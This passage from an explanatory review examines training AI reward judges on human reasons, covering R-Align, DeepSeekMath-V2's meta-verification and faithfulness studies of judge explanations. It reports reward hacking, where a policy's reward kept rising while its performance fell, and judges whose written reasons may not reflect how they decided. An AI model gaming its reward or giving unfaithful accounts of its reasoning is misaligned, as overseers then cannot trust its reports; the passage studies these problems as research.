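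Most comparison datasets contain no written critiques. Only 36,000 of the 164,000 comparisons in their main experiment had them, so they trained a further model to predict the reward for reasons on the others. They kept updating this model as the judge changed, because its predictions became less accurate when they didn't. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, adding the reward for reasons raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual scores.)

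### Whether better reasons make a better reward

A judge's reasons could matter even if they don't make its verdicts more accurate, because a policy trained against the judge may exploit whatever the judge responds to. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose verdicts on HelpSteer3 were right 74.1% and 74.7% of the time. The second judge gave reasons that didn't match a reference in 59% of its right verdicts, compared with 40% for the first. A policy trained against the first judge improved, while one trained against the second got worse even as its reward kept rising.

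They then related several judges' scores to the average performance of the policies that trained against them. A policy's performance had a correlation of 0.37 with the accuracy of its judge's verdicts, and 0.95 with the share of cases in which the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right. The difference depends heavily on the judge whose policy collapsed. Across the six policies whose average scores the paper lists, the two correlations are 0.81 and 0.90. Good reasons may still predict a better policy, but this sample is too small to show that they predict it much better than accurate verdicts do.

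The references also came mostly from a language model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reason for each known verdict, or combined the annotators' comments where these existed, and then decided whether each judge's reasons matched. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself the judge, only 2% to 6% of its correct verdicts had unmatched reasons, the lowest rates of any model, as one would expect when a model is compared with its own explanations. Lai and colleagues take the low rates of several strong models as a sign that good comparisons usually have one objective justification, but models with similar training could also agree because they share habits.

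Training the judge on reasons helped the policy overall. With the larger judge, the policy averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the judge was trained on verdicts alone. The largest differences, of 4.0 to 4.5 points, were on three tests of general conversation, and the differences in mathematics and science were smaller. Still, on two sets of competition mathematics problems, none of the six trained policies beat the original model by more than 0.1 points.

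### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematical proofs by training a verifier, a generative reward model that reads a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematical experts scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the verifier received more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

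This left the description of the flaws unchecked. Suppose an expert gives solution B a score of 0 because it ignores the 9 pencils Maya gave away. A verifier that also gives 0, but wrongly lists 4 × 12 = 48 as the mistake, would still earn the full reward.

To prevent this, experts scored a sample of the verifier's written analyses on whether each reported flaw was real and whether the flaws justified the proof's score. A second verifier learned to predict the experts' scores, a process called meta-verification. The first verifier then trained further on its earlier reward multiplied by the second verifier's score. An invented flaw now lowered the reward even when the proof's score was right.

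The average quality of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the second verifier measured the quality of the analyses, and the first had just been trained to get high scores from it, so some of the rise could come from analyses that the second verifier overrates. Independent expert scores for analyses from before and after the training would show whether this is the case.

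The verifier then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. This proof generator also had to assess its own work, and a quarter of its reward depended on that assessment. It could therefore earn something by admitting a flaw it couldn't repair. For hard problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs:

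| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and that the generator usually identified the real flaws in the others.

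This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to write valid reasoning from a learned judge. People checked whole arguments here, whereas most of the earlier experiments measured success by the final answer or with another AI judge. But these people were experts who knew how to check proofs, and they scored each proof separately instead of comparing proofs. The results also don't show how much the second verifier contributed, because the single system tested used it throughout.

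### Using a reason to pick out a feature

A reward model can also learn from reasons without writing any. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes a robotics method that uses each stated reason to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. In its main experiment, a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one is always red, so a reward model can fit every comparison by favoring red.

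Each comparison comes with a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a vector ψ, a list of numbers that defines a direction. Another network converts the recording of the robot into a vector φ of the same length. The method splits φ into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

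Training requires the part along the reason to explain the preference. The stricter version of the method also penalizes any difference between the two recordings in the reward from the remainder. The table below shows how often reward models that saw camera images preferred the correct recording of the picking task after the researchers swapped the cubes' colors.

| Training method | Two tasks | Four tasks |
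|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an additional training signal, without the split | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| Reasons with the split | 70.7% | 96.0% |

The method doesn't need a reason for every comparison. In a version without images, accuracy with swapped colors was 54% without reasons, 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons and 82% with reasons for all of them.

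The reason probably helps because it is the same in both tasks, while the larger cube is red in the picking task and blue in the pushing task. If the network represented redness along the direction for "larger", it would fit the picking task but fail on the pushing task. Training on the picking task alone would not prevent this mistake. Similarly, attaching "because its steps follow" to thousands of comparisons between reasoning chains would presumably not separate validity from length if the valid solution were always longer.

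In the simulated experiments, a program generated both the preferences and the reasons, so every reason given was the true reason for the preference. Assuming the same of human annotators would be optimistic.

### Whether the stated reason decides the verdict

An annotator may prefer response A because it looks more thorough, then search response B for a fault and give that as the reason. The annotator need not be lying. When Baron and Hershey's students judged decisions, outcomes swayed even the students who thought outcomes shouldn't count. A judge rewarded for matching human reasons would then learn what people write to justify their choices.

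The reasons a judge gives for its verdict may not be the ones that led to it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of language-model judges, describes earlier experiments in which models used hidden hints to answer questions but left the hints out of their explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that the concepts an explanation mentions can differ from the ones that changed the model's output. A judge could choose answer A because of its length but write that answer B skips a required subtraction. It would earn the same reward as a judge that chose A because it noticed the missing step.

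Multiplying the rewards for verdict and reasons doesn't rule this out, because it rewards a judge for getting both right without testing whether the reasons led to the verdict. Writing the reasons first lets them influence the verdict, but the judge may already have settled on one before writing them.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, tested part of this connection. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important strength or fault, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed accordingly. After they trained a Llama judge on the quality of its reasons, it updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. The judge's reasons had become more responsive to the text, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the reasons reflect how the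 judge decides.

A more direct test, like the one for a policy's chain, would change the judge's reasons and leave the two solutions unchanged. If "B skips the subtraction" were replaced with "A skips the subtraction", a verdict that depends on the written reason should change, unless the judge corrects the false statement.

How much this objection matters depends on how the developer uses the judge. If the judge only supplies a reward, the developer mainly needs its verdicts to follow validity, even when length, tone and the answer suggest otherwise. Training on reasons might achieve this even if the explanations are partly unfaithful, and the gains on RM-Bench are modest evidence that it helps. If people read the judge's reasons to decide whether to trust it, unfaithful reasons could mislead them.

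### Flaws that the annotators missed

Training a judge to match human reasons may also teach it to leave out what people overlook. Suppose solution B contained a further error that none of the annotators saw, and the judge put it at the top of its list. The two matching reasons would move from first and third place to second and fourth, and average precision would fall from 0.42 to 0.25. F1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.50, which is just too low for the bonus. The judge would therefore receive a lower reward than if it had left the error out.

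If the annotators preferred the wrong solution because they missed the error, a judge that chose the right one would get no reward under either method. Biases that most annotators share, such as leniency toward believable conclusions, would affect both the verdicts and the reasons. Splitting the comments into single points could make this worse. If one annotator found an error and another denied it, discarding conflicting statements, as instructed, could remove the only correct criticism.

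Wang, Wang and colleagues recognize the related limit that critiques from one group of annotators may not suit people from other regions or cultures. This matters more for judging taste than for judging validity, though people also differ on how many steps a proof may leave out.

Sun, Bai and colleagues train judges without using human reasons. They argue that a reason can differ from a reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on a false claim. Their method breaks a judge's explanation into claims and scores whether the claims are supported, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether together they justify the verdict. A claim gets no more credit than the weakest claim it depends on. When several explanations reach the correct verdict, the judge learns to prefer the one with the highest score. On RM-Bench, this raised accuracy by 2.7 and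 3.7 points over training on verdicts alone. But language models make these assessments, so the method is subject to the models' blind spots instead of people's.

DeepSeekMath-V2 offers a partial solution. Its experts judged the flaws that the verifier reported, so they didn't have to find every flaw themselves. An expert who had missed the extra error in solution B might recognize it in the verifier's report. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. This helps when experts overlook an error, but less when they have a misconception about which inferences are valid, because they would then reject the correct criticism.

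Language models can find such checking difficult. Wang, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand and asked models whether each was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of them, GPT-5 mini on 49% and GPT-4o mini on 27%. When the models instead compared the critiques' main points with human critiques, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. GPT-4o mini's initial score is much worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, which could happen if most critiques were wrong and the model accepted nearly all of them. The sample is very small, and these models had no special training in checking critiques, unlike DeepSeek's second verifier. Still, the results suggest that a developer can't simply ask another model whether a judge's reasons are sound.

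### Each checker needs a check

The first verifier checks the proof, the second checks the first, something else has to check the second, and so on. Demski described this regress for feedback on reasoning. Matching has a regress too, because another model decides whether two reasons mean the same thing, and its decisions also need checking.

Adding a level can still be worthwhile if its task is easier than the one below. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that two quite different language models gave almost the same rationale consistency scores when they did the matching, presumably because comparing two short criticisms is easier than judging two long responses. This agreement shows that the matching is consistent, but the human reasons could still be wrong.

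It also helps if the levels make different mistakes. In DeepSeekMath-V2 they may not, because one model was trained to do both kinds of checking and the proof generator started as a copy of the verifier. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced human labels entirely. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and further checks confirmed or rejected the flaws it reported. If no flaw was confirmed, the proof received a score of 1. A proof with an error that the model consistently fails to detect would therefore be labeled perfect, and the next verifier would learn to accept that error. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

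*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a second verifier to train a proof verifier. It accepts a proof only if the verifier finds it correct in all eight independent attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of catching a particular error, at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time. But if each attempt had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the system would reject 34% of sound proofs. And if the verifier has learned to accept a certain kind of invalid step, all eight attempts will accept it.

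A check from outside the system can reveal such an error. A proof checker such as Lean can check formal proofs, but most other reasoning has to be checked by people at some point. For DeepSeekMath-V2, experts graded its answers to 24 contest problems. They could catch an error that every verifier had missed, as long as they didn't share the misconception behind it.
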